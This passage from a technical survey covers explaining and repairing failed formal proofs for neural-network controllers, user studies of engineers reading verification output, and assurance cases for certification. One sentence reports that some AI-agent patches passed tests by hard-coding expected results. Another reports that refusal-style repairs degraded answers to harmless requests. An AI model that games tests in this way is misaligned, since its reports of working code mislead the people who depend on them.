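After the repair, all the predicted failures are gone, but the car now also stands still 100 m from the edge, which is a sign that the explanation is wrong. A developer who looked only at the verdict would take the explanation as confirmed. To notice the problem, the developer has to compare the old and new controllers in states where the old one was safe.

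The test also needs a control, as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows with a language model. A standard method had identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, small components that pass information between words, as the place where the model represents truthfulness. Editing only those heads made its answers about as truthful as retraining the whole model did, which seemed to confirm the explanation. But the best edits to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. In tests of 24 individual heads, editing a single head was enough in five cases, and the standard method had selected none of those five heads.

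*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the place where a model recalls a fact is not always the best place to edit it. Across layers, the measures of recall and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. A failed repair therefore does not refute an explanation of where the model recalls a fact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also intervening on unrelated parts of the network and testing on new inputs.

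For a controller, the developer could run the test like this:

1. List the failing regions that the suspected cause should explain, and those that it should not.
2. Retrain the network with only that cause removed. Train a second network for just as long, with the cause left in.
3. Verify both and compare their failing regions with the list. Compare their actions in safe states with those of the original.

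If the listed failures disappear only from the first network, and little else changes, the explanation has passed a serious test. If they disappear from both, the extra training alone was probably enough. If they remain in both, the proposed cause may be wrong, or a second cause may be sufficient by itself, as with the toy car's excessive speed and late decision. The highway study had no second network, so it could not distinguish these possibilities. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would also help, since two networks can differ by chance.

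Necessary explanations suggest a quicker test, because they list the obstacles whose removal prevents a crash. A developer may think the network handles two obstacles badly only when they are close together. If that is right, moving them apart should prevent the crash, and moving other obstacles should not.

Some successful repairs provide almost no evidence about what caused the failure. A shield can stop crashes whatever is wrong with the network. ReachECO identifies which actions to change but not why training produced them. In Car2D, there may have been no fault to explain. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 runs, but those runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells. Changing these cells was enough for a proof, but Kresse and colleagues say the cells may correspond either to rare failures or to an approximation that was too cautious.

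### Why the whole system needs verifying again

A repaired controller takes the system to states that the old one never reached. The car that now brakes 50 m from the obstacle is still moving at 15 m/s when it is 32.5 m away, and nobody has checked what the original network does there. Checking only the repaired state would not reveal whether the network then holds that speed, which would leave the car 17.5 m from the obstacle a second later when it needs 22.5 m to stop.

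A repair can introduce faults in similar cases that broad tests miss. *PatchBench* (2026) measured this for methods that stop language models from giving unwanted answers. After one such repair, a model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.07 percentage points, but its score on harmless requests similar to the repaired ones fell by 26.3 points. A controller's average reward could hide a local fault in the same way, so developers should test the states around each repair separately.

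In ordinary software, a related problem is that patches can pass the tests without correcting the fault. *EviACT* (2026) manually checked 100 patches from an AI agent that had passed every test, and found that 78 were correct, 12 only fitted the tests and 10 remained undecided. Some of the 12 hard-coded the expected result. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes security patches that stopped the reported crash but failed on variants of the same input.

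*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the checks that guide a repair from those that developers keep for the final assessment. This separation matters less for a formal proof than for a test, because a proof covers every case in the model. But a repair loop that runs until the verifier accepts the controller can still produce one that passes only because of a bug in the verifier or a mistake in the model. A final check with a second verifier and a different simulator, neither used in the repair, could expose such a controller. The developers can then include the result, along with the prediction they wrote down beforehand, in the evidence for certification.

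## Testing whether engineers understand the explanation

A correct explanation is of little use to a developer who misreads it. Researchers can measure understanding by giving engineers tasks with known answers. Asking them whether an explanation was clear is easier, but what they report often doesn't match how well they do on the tasks.

### Raw output and explanation at Bosch

The most direct evidence comes from Bosch. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues followed a protocol they had published in 2021. They first surveyed 41 of the company's automotive engineers, all with some experience of formal methods. Thirty found it at least slightly hard to identify which formal specifications were inconsistent, and 30 found it at least slightly hard to understand the cause. So did seven of the 11 self-rated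 experts. The tool they mentioned most often was a model checker, so many of them already had counterexamples to work from. One expert commented that the key question is "whether the model or the specification is wrong".

The explanation in the study is for systems made of components. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. A model checker tests whether the guarantees of the parts are enough to ensure the guarantee of the whole. If they are not, it returns a long formula that combines all the contracts, and a run that violates it. A program then turns this output into an explanation:

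1. It finds the specifications in the formula that conflict, and the parts of them responsible for the conflict.
2. It looks up the components they belong to.
3. It marks the states in the run where the conflict appears, and the variables involved.
4. It writes the result in sentences with a fixed pattern, and adds the values that the marked variables should have had.

For example, one of the test systems is an electronic power steering unit with two redundant channels. The unit as a whole guarantees that the primary channel is always the master and the secondary channel always the slave. The explanation shows this guarantee next to the component guarantee that conflicts with it, and shows that the primary channel is passive in the third state of the run, where it should be the master.

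In the experiment, thirteen engineers first diagnosed a fault in a simple airbag system using the model checker's raw output. Within fifteen days, they watched a video about the explanations and used one to diagnose a fault in the steering unit, a commercial Bosch product.

| Correct answers, out of 13 engineers | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Both faulty components | 8 | 10 |
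| All inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Only some of the inconsistent specifications | 1 | 4 |
| Reason for the inconsistency | 4 | 11 |
| A fix | 4 | 9 |
| What the system should have done instead | 4 | 7 |

The first three rows are weaker evidence than the others because the explanation names the faulty components and specifications, so an engineer could copy them. Whether engineers could identify the reason for the inconsistency is a better measure, and the number who did rose from four to 11. Luck is an unlikely cause because, if seven people changed their result and each was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all seven improving would be 1 in 128.

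The explanation seems to have helped mainly with finding the fault. Of the five engineers who found at least part of the fault from the raw output, four also found a fix. With the explanation, all 13 found at least part of the fault, but only nine found a fix. Two participants said that repairing the fault was still hard.

The engineers' opinions improved more than their answers. Twelve of the 13 found the explanation easy to understand, compared with six for the raw output. All 13 agreed that the explanation saved time and made them more confident that they understood the fault, although four of them did not find a correct fix. Only six had agreed with the matching statements about the raw output, but the first questionnaire asked whether the output made them "confident", while the second asked whether the explanation made them "more confident", which is easier to agree with. Only four thought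 they would probably or definitely use the approach in their own projects, mostly because it did not fit their existing tools.

The study had no control group, so Kaleeswaran and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the explanation. The engineers had already practised on the airbag system. They also knew that the people running the study had developed the explanation, which may have made them generous. Other differences made the second test harder. Seven of the 13 engineers called the steering unit difficult, while 11 had said the airbag system was not difficult. The researchers had also highlighted the faulty specification in the raw output, which a model checker would not do. The study does show that most of these engineers could correctly diagnose a fault in a realistic system when they had the explanation.

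### Judging every run that a specification allows

Engineers also have to judge whether a specification is right, and people seem to find this much harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the common claim in robotics research that people can check a robot's behaviour by reading its formal specification. They found 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on people.

Their specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses rules about quantities over time. For example, F[0,30](g < 1) means that the distance g to the goal falls below 1 at some point in the first 30 steps. G[0,30](r > 1) means that the distance r to the nearest opponent stays above 1 throughout those steps.

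The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods. Each judged 30 cases from a simulated game of capture the flag. They saw the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The F rule above would not guarantee a win by itself, because it permits a plan that runs into an opponent on the way to the goal.

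Participants had three possible answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had imagined one winning plan. In safety work, wrongly judging a specification valid is the more dangerous error, because it means approving a rule that permits an accident.

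The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only source of difficulty.

People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence is a poor reason to skip a check. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but not by enough to be useful.

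A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tested whether working through examples would help. Two groups had to draw runs that obeyed the specification before they could answer. They needed three winning runs to answer "valid" and one losing run to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked that each run obeyed the specification. A third group just read the specification.

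| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the specification | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, although drawing runs took nearly twice as long. These figures exclude eight people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65%, but this is not an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between only two answers and would have scored 50% by guessing. This time they were not significantly better at judging valid specifications than invalid ones, so the bias towards acceptance may depend on the task.

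In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs that participants drew broke the specification. But drawing runs correctly did not guarantee a correct answer. When the specification was unsafe, runs drawn with wrong answers obeyed it more often than runs drawn with right answers. The participants who answered wrongly could follow the specification and find safe runs, but three safe runs do not prove that no unsafe run exists. One participant had a better strategy, which was to search for counterexamples much as a verifier does: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

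### Why understanding a counterexample is a different task

In both STL studies, participants had to consider every run that a rule allows, as a verifier does. After a failed proof, the verifier has often already found a bad run, or counterexample, and the developer needs to know why it happens. Judging a single run is probably easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from a study by Greenman and others, in which students and researchers decided whether one run satisfied a rule. Those participants were right more often, although they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. The scores of 45% and 65% are therefore not estimates of how many developers would understand a counterexample.

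They are more relevant to the decisions a developer makes before and after looking for a cause. The developer first has to judge whether the specification is right, and later whether a proposed repair covers every case. A few good runs can mislead the developer about the repair as easily as they misled the participants.

The Bosch task is closer to debugging, but neither of its systems contained a neural network. An engineer can point to the wrong line in a contract, whereas a learned controller may fail because of something missing from training data that the engineer has never seen.

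Sometimes the verifier returns no counterexample. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) asked users of tools for verifying security protocols what they do when this happens. The most common answers, each chosen by 11 of 16 respondents, were simplifying the model, adding intermediate steps to the proof and re-examining the modelling assumptions. Users often had to work out for themselves where the problem was and what caused it.

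Experts who write proofs about ordinary software seem to rely heavily on trial and error. In *What's in a Proof?* (2025), they ran the verifier an average of 3.4 times a minute in the programming language F* and 9.1 times a minute in Verus, another such language. The verifier in the highway study took 3.6 hours, so a developer can make only two attempts a day and needs to learn much more from each failure.

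### Pictures and familiar terms

A single run is easy to draw, but some specifications are about what remains possible, such as "the car can always still avoid a crash". To refute this, the verifier must find a state from which every sequence of actions ends in a crash. If the controller has three actions available at each step and the crash is three steps away, there are 3³ = 27 sequences to consider.

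*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) shows how to draw witnesses and counterexamples for CTL, a logic for statements about branching possibilities. In its example, a player throws a two-sided die and moves along a board, and the question is whether the player can win without ever throwing a 1. The diagram proves that this is impossible by showing that every path ends in a loss, repeats in a loop or reaches a throw of 1. It marks a state as "closed" when it includes every step out of that state, so the reader knows that none is missing.

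Rensink works out the smallest diagram that proves the answer but recommends a slightly larger one. The smallest diagram leaves out facts that are unnecessary for the proof but that readers may wonder about, such as whether an intermediate state already meets one of the conditions. The smallest explanation may therefore not always be the easiest to understand. Rensink bases his recommendation on judgement rather than a user test, and he notes that pictures help people only when the model is small.

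Another option is to translate the counterexample into familiar terms. A solver can return thousands or even millions of true-or-false values, most of them irrelevant. The method in *Why does it fail?* keeps a part of the requirement if changing that part's truth value would change the truth of the whole. When this test doesn't determine which parts to keep, the method uses scores for how interesting each concept is. If a railway signal is green although its route is unsafe, the method looks up the definition of "safe" and repeats the process, which might lead to a set of points in the wrong position. Because someone has to choose the scores, it would make sense to test different choices on signalling engineers.

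### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain almost any failure in readable prose, and developers tend to like the explanations. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*, Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025) invited 811 developers to rate model-written explanations of ten failures in GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and tests software. Of those invited, 31 took part. In about 83% of ratings, developers agreed that the explanation accurately reflected the failure, and in 78% they agreed that it diagnosed the failure accurately.

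These figures measure how correct the explanations seemed to the developers. The developers could read the log beside each explanation, but they did not have to answer questions with known answers, so they could have rated a convincing but wrong explanation highly. A build log is also easier to explain than a counterexample from formal verification in one respect, because a log often includes an error message in words, while a counterexample may contain only values. The explanations came from Llama 3, now an old model, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

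Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, compared explanations with the trace, the record of every value at every step of the failing run. They used eight counterexamples from hardware designs in which they had planted faults. Before running the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they wrote down the correct answers. An explanation counted as faithful only if it met all four of these conditions:

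- It gives the step at which the check failed.
- It identifies the signals responsible.
- It identifies the right kind of fault.
- It makes no claims about signals that the trace does not support.

With a simple prompt, three of the eight explanations were faithful. All eight identified the right signals and none invented any, but only four gave the right step and only five gave the right kind of fault. In long traces, the model sometimes gave the step where the signals first went wrong instead of the later step where the check failed.

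A better prompt, which described each kind of fault, produced faithful explanations in all six cases where the researchers tried it without further help. The other two cases needed hints written specifically for them. The final score of eight out of eight is therefore too optimistic for new failures, since a developer who could write such hints would already know much of the answer. The prompt also stated the failing step, which the explanations had to get right. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find a fault.

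For a controller, it would be better to ask both when the specification was violated and when the violation became unavoidable. In the earlier example of the car that never brakes for an obstacle 70 m ahead, the car crashes at 3.5 seconds, but its last chance to stop in time is the decision at 1 second. An explanation that gave only the time of the crash would be faithful to the trace but direct the developer to the wrong decision.

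### Checking a fluent explanation against the trace

The developer can check an explanation by splitting it into separate claims. Suppose a language model gives this explanation of the crash: "At 3 seconds the car was 10 m from the obstacle. It braked too late because the sensor detected the obstacle late. Braking at 2 seconds would have prevented the crash." Most of this is wrong or unsupported, even though it sounds plausible.

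| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car was 10 m away at 3 seconds | Look up the distance in the trace | True |
| The car braked too late | Look up the commands | False, because it never braked |
| The sensor detected the obstacle late | Look for the sensor's readings | Unsupported if the trace contains only true positions |
| Braking at 2 seconds would have prevented the crash | Change that decision and rerun | False, because the car still hits the obstacle at 10 m/s |

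A program can check each claim about the run against the trace if the language model has to give a step, a variable and a value for it. Claims about what would have happened under different conditions need another simulation. Claims about training need evidence from outside the trace, such as a comparison of networks trained with and without the suspected cause.

Making the failing case easy to run also helps. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes Proof2Test, a tool that turns the counterexample from a failed proof about a program into an ordinary test. Solvers often return needlessly large numbers, so minimising the counterexample first makes the failure easier to follow. A developer can then change one value at a time and compare the result with the explanation.

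### A test based on predictions and repairs

An engineer who understands why a controller fails should be able to predict where else it will fail and choose a repair that works. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this kind of prediction for language models, with 28 student volunteers. For controllers, the verifier or simulator can supply the correct answers.

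A test could use the toy car, whose two-unit network makes it drive too fast between 2 and 4 m from the edge. All the engineers would receive the counterexample p = 3.5 m, but only some would also receive an explanation of how the network's speed rises too steeply with distance. They would then say which of four new positions are unsafe: 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 5 m. The correct answer is 2.5 and 3 m, which they could not work out from the counterexample alone.

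The engineers also choose between two repairs, a speed limit of 6 m/s and one of 3 m/s. With the 6 m/s limit, the car is safe at 3.5 m (3.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5) but still unsafe at 2.5 m (2.5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5). The 3 m/s limit makes every position safe. An engineer who understood only the counterexample could easily choose the wrong repair.

A full test could work like this:

1. Plant a known fault in each of two controllers of similar difficulty. Write down the correct answers before anyone takes part.
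2. Divide the engineers into two groups at random. One group gets the raw counterexample for the first controller and the explanation for the second, and the other group gets the reverse. This separates the effect of the explanation from that of practice.
3. For each controller, ask for predictions about ten new states, five of which fail. Ask how confident the engineer is in each prediction.
4. Ask the engineer to choose a repair from a list that includes one that fixes only the counterexample, and one that corrects the specification instead of the controller. Apply the chosen repair, verify the system again and check that it still does its job.
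5. Add a few failures with fluent but false explanations, after warning everyone that some explanations will be wrong. Count how many the engineers reject.
6. Report accuracy separately for failing and safe states, so that a habit of always giving the same answer is visible. Compare confidence in right and wrong answers, and include the people who gave up.

The participants should be people who would do the repair, including those who train networks and may never have used a verifier. They can rate the explanation's clarity at the end, to help improve its presentation.

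The number of engineers the test needs depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, as in Hurley and colleagues' study, and each engineer's two scores are unrelated. The test would then need about 35 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. For a gain of 20 points, it would need about 11, fewer than took part in the experiment at Bosch.

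## Using the explanation in an assurance case and for certification

After developers have explained and repaired a failure, they must still convince a certifier, who usually took no part in the work, that the system is safe enough to use. In many industries they do this with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A failed proof removes part of that argument, and the explanation helps the developers work out which other parts they must remove.

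### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim attributes some property to the system or its surroundings. Evidence, such as a measurement, test or proof, supports a claim directly. The argument connects them in steps, each deriving a broader claim from narrower ones, up to a top claim such as "the car never goes over the edge". The whole case depends on assumptions about the environment, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying these is often the most difficult and error-prone part of an engineering project.

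A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the case. For instance, a counterexample contradicts a claim, while a bug in the verifier discredits evidence. If all the test drives were on dry roads, their results are still true, but they don't support a claim about rain. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no new information would overturn it. Since developers can rarely be certain of that, it makes sense for them to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

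An "unknown" verdict only leaves a claim without support, so the developers can look for other evidence. After a real counterexample, they have to change the claim or the system, however good the other evidence is.

### A failed proof in the toy car's assurance case

Suppose the developers want to use the toy car's two-unit network, which drives towards the edge at up to 8 m/s. Their top claim is that the car never goes over the edge, and it depends on four narrower claims:

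| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Any controller that obeys the rule p + Tv > 0 keeps the car off the edge | A proof in KeYmaera X |
| The network obeys the rule at every position | 1,000 simulated drives without a crash, and a verifier's proof, still to come |
| The next decision always comes within 0.5 seconds | Timing tests on the car |
| The position reading is accurate | Calibration records |

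The verifier then finds that the network breaks the rule between 2 and 4 m. This defeater contradicts the second claim, so the top claim is no longer supported. The developers don't yet know whether they can trust the rest.

They investigate and find that the training simulator ran the network every 0.1 seconds, not every 0.5. At 8 m/s, the car covers 0.8 m between decisions in the simulator but 4 m in reality. The network therefore learned speeds that were safe only in the simulator. When the developers run the verifier again with T = 0.1, the network passes, as this explanation predicts. (Retraining one network at each interval would be a stronger test.)

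The explanation reveals a second defeater. The 1,000 simulated drives also used the 0.1-second interval, so they don't support a claim about a car that may take 0.5 seconds to decide. Any other assurance case that relies on that simulator is open to the same doubt. The proof of the rule is still valid because it holds for any T, and the timing tests and calibration records are still usable as evidence because they come from the car itself.

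A different cause would have undermined different claims. If the developers had trained the network on data from a real car whose sensor read 2 m too low, the counterexamples could have been the same, but the developers would have had to doubt the calibration records.

To repair the system, they add a limiter that caps the speed at 3 m/s, and they verify the network and limiter together. The tightest case is at 1.75 m, where the network first reaches 3 m/s. After 0.5 seconds the car is at 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 m, so the proof succeeds.

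Because this margin depends on timing, they recheck the timing tests and find that the computer once took 0.8 seconds while a maintenance program was running. With that delay, the car would go from 1.75 m to 1.75 − 2.4 = −0.65 m. They forbid driving while that program runs and add an interlock to enforce this.

The new top claim is that the car never goes over the edge when the limiter is active and the maintenance program is off. This claim is weaker than the old one, and it needs new evidence that the limiter and the interlock work. The limiter also makes the car less useful, since driving 90 m now takes 30 seconds instead of about 11.

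The explanation suggests another repair that the list of failing positions does not. The original network is safe for any interval T below 0.375 seconds, because the tightest case is then at 3 m, where the rule requires 3 − 8T > 0. A computer fast enough to achieve such an interval would let the car keep its original speed.

Goodloe, the NASA researcher, doubted that showing developers the inner workings of a network contributes to assurance. In this example the explanation proves nothing about safety, but it gives the developers a reason to withdraw evidence they would otherwise have left in the case. They should also leave the defeaters and their resolution in the case, because an engineer who later replaces the computer needs to know why the interval matters.

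### Narrowing a claim by trial and error

Developers can also reach a weaker claim without knowing why the stronger one failed. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents an assurance case for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The two main claims in the argument are that the insulin controller is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate, and that the network making those predictions is good enough.

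The network predicted glucose for the next 30 minutes from an hour of readings, insulin doses and meals. Its typical error on test data was 3.03 mg/dL, well below the limit of 12. Bagheri and colleagues then used a verifier to check properties based on how the body works, for example that glucose rises after a large meal. The network violated every property when the input ranges came from the data and the thresholds were informed by earlier research.

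They narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some of the properties held. One property limits how far glucose can jump between consecutive values. It held for readings between 130 and 180 mg/dL, and also between 109 and 180, but the device is supposed to keep patients between 70 and 180. Another property requires the prediction to exceed 200 after a meal of a certain size. It held when every earlier reading was exactly 180, but failed when the readings could be anywhere from 180 to 183. A larger network passed that test but failed one that the smaller network had passed.

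These weaker claims are true of the network, but they are hard to use in an argument about patients, because the proof requires glucose to stay in a range and a patient's glucose may not. A monitor would have to hand control to something simpler whenever the readings left that range. It is also unclear what to change in the network. Bagheri and colleagues suspect that the network did not learn enough about the body from its training data, and 99.75% of their samples were in the normal range, but they list tracing a violation back to its origin as an open problem.

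### Explanations as evidence in a ventilator study

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) include explanations in an assurance case as evidence in their own right. Their network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long risks complications such as pneumonia.

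The choice of a neural network itself needed justification, because simpler models are easier to understand. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.923 and the best of the simpler models, logistic regression, scored 0.827. Jia and colleagues accepted the harder model and used three methods to explain it:

| Method | What it found | Claim it supported |
|---|---|---|
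| Influence functions | Some training cases made a prediction worse | The training respects the safety requirement |
| Feature importance (DeepLIFT) | The network relies most on sedation, oxygen supply, ventilator mode and two airway pressures | The predictions rest on clinically relevant factors |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | For one patient, at least five of 25 inputs changed before the prediction did | The predictions are robust |

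Influence functions come closest to explaining a failure. They estimate how the error on a test case would change if one training case, z, counted slightly more:

influence of z = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error that training is meant to reduce, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive value means z makes the test prediction worse. The formula avoids retraining the network once for every training case.

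Jia and colleagues suspected that patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours were bad training examples. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with these patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients who had needed the tube again, and among the most influential patients of this kind, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left these patients out of the training data.

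This is useful for debugging but is weak evidence. If a fifth of the training cases came from such patients, we would expect three out of 15 by chance. The result also concerns a single test patient.

The feature ranking agreed with the medical literature and with the clinicians' expectations, and age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. This does not rule out a hidden fault, because attribution is better at confirming a suspected feature than at finding an unexpected one. Jia and colleagues marked the robustness claim as incomplete because the counterfactuals again covered only one patient. DiCE also can't prove that no smaller change would alter the prediction. Such a proof would need a verifier, as in the certified explanations of single outputs.

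Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in an assurance case but not sufficient. Researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of an explanation, and which method does best depends on the evaluation. An explanation added after training is also only an approximation of the network, since a completely faithful explanation could replace the network. It describes what the network does, but deciding whether that behaviour is right takes clinical judgement. The system would still need other evidence, such as clinical trials, conventional software checks and perhaps formal verification. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, also see explanations as an aid to certification but warn that they can create a false sense of understanding.

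### Models and proofs as explanations

Where a proof exists, it can explain to a certifier why the system is safe. Mitsch argues that certifiers should examine both how accurately the model reflects reality and what the proof's main arguments are. The invariant is the shortest summary of the proof. For the toy car, the invariant is p > 0, and a certifier has to accept that it is true at the start, that it stays true from one decision to the next, and that the car stays off the edge as long as it holds.

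The proof splits the second of these points into a part about the controller and a part about motion. If the guarantee fails because the network chose a bad speed, only the part about the controller is invalid, and developers can reuse the part about motion for the next network.

A certifier can also change the invariant to see how much margin the argument has. With the speed limiter, a toy car that starts at least 0.25 m from the edge is always at least that far away when it stops or reaches its next decision. The proof would therefore still work with "p > 0.2" in place of "p > 0", but not with "p > 0.3".

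Mitsch also proposes using runtime monitors as evidence about the model. A monitor that ModelPlex derives from the proof can show which parts of the model a set of tests covers and whether the simulator resembles the real system in the ways that matter for safety. In the toy car's case, such a comparison could have exposed the difference between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds before anyone relied on the simulated drives.

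A computer-checked proof may have millions of steps, which no certifier will read. KeYmaera X lets its users start with the main steps and expand any of them into more basic ones. This makes the proof easier to explore, but Mitsch still calls presentation a challenge. He also notes that a proof can succeed vacuously, so a certifier needs evidence that the model includes the dangerous cases. He bases his argument on what formal methods make possible, not on a test with certifiers. Such a test would be worth running, because people familiar with formal methods confidently misjudged specifications in the study by Siu and colleagues.

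### Relying less on the learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to certify it. They would rather surround it with simpler systems that engineers do understand.

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing. Aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing by examining the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of confidence is currently infeasible for neural networks, because developers develop them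 by experiment and can't examine their inner workings in enough detail.

Their model is a nuclear power station, which has several layers of protection. The ordinary control system runs the plant efficiently, and a limitation system intervenes if the plant nears the edge of its safe range. If that fails too, a simple and thoroughly checked shutdown system stops the reactor. In a self-driving car, the equivalents could be a neural network that drives, a differently built network that detects only hazards, and conventional emergency braking. The safety claim would depend on the emergency braking. The second network would reduce sudden stops, for example by changing lanes early to avoid an object that the first had classified as an empty box.

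Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about how much credit to give the extra layers. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But a scene that makes one network fail may well make another fail, and nobody can feasibly test for independence at this level. If the second system fails in even a tenth of the cases where the first does, the combined rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

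The approach works best when the last layer doesn't need machine learning. An aircraft that must stay within a fixed area can have a conventional navigation system as its guard. A car in traffic has to recognise other road users, which is much harder to check. In 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian in Arizona 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. But the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", so it never predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception would not have helped.

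Layered protection reduces the need to explain the network but doesn't remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring lesser claims as early warnings, such as a claim that a car stays at least one metre from pedestrians. Coming closer is not yet an accident, but if one car often does so, its sensors may be dirty, and if the whole fleet does, the design or the assurance case may be at fault. Developers have to make the same kind of diagnosis after a failed proof. For a system with a simple and trustworthy guard, such as the toy car, the layered approach is probably the better basis for certification, and explanations mainly help keep the guard's interventions rare. When the guard itself relies on a learned component, the certifier has a stronger reason to ask why that component fails.

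### Laws, standards and guidance

Few of the texts that developers work with are binding:

| Text | Standing |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with duties that start on different dates |
| EASA's rules on trustworthy AI | Proposed, not yet in force |
| EASA's concept paper on AI | Guidance |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance | A plan for future work |
| DO-178C and its formal methods supplement | Industry guidelines that aviation regulators accept as a way to comply |
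| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, still a draft in 2025 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary standards for road vehicles and autonomous products |

#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations by audience. Development and post-operations explanations are for the engineers who build a system and the people who investigate it afterwards, while operational explanations are for users such as pilots. An earlier issue of EASA's concept paper puts "development & post-ops" explainability under AI assurance and has a separate chapter on human factors. Another EASA guidance document also separates development and post-operations explainability from operational explainability. An explanation of a failed proof belongs in the development and post-operations category.

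*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements will depend on how much authority the AI has and how much it affects safety.

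The concept paper's latest issue, from June 2026, extends the agency's work to advanced automation and reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train the controllers discussed here.

The 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out principles and planned work but imposes no requirements on applicants. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular joint reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

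The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aircraft products that contain AI. Such a standard is voluntary, but it becomes important when a regulator accepts it as a way to meet the rules, as regulators have done with DO-178C, the guidelines for conventional aircraft software.

#### Road vehicles and medical devices

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety standards to AI components. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more generally and is built around the safety case, an assurance case about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby note that UL 4600 has extensive requirements for the early-warning measures described above. A manufacturer that follows it therefore has to collect evidence that its safety claims still hold in use, and has a reason to investigate when they don't.

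Binding vehicle rules can regulate how a vehicle behaves without prescribing the technology it uses. The US road safety regulator, for instance, has finalised a rule that will make automatic emergency braking standard on passenger cars. A manufacturer can comply without explaining how any network inside the system works.

Bagheri and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance on infusion pumps, suggests that manufacturers submit an assurance case before marketing a device.

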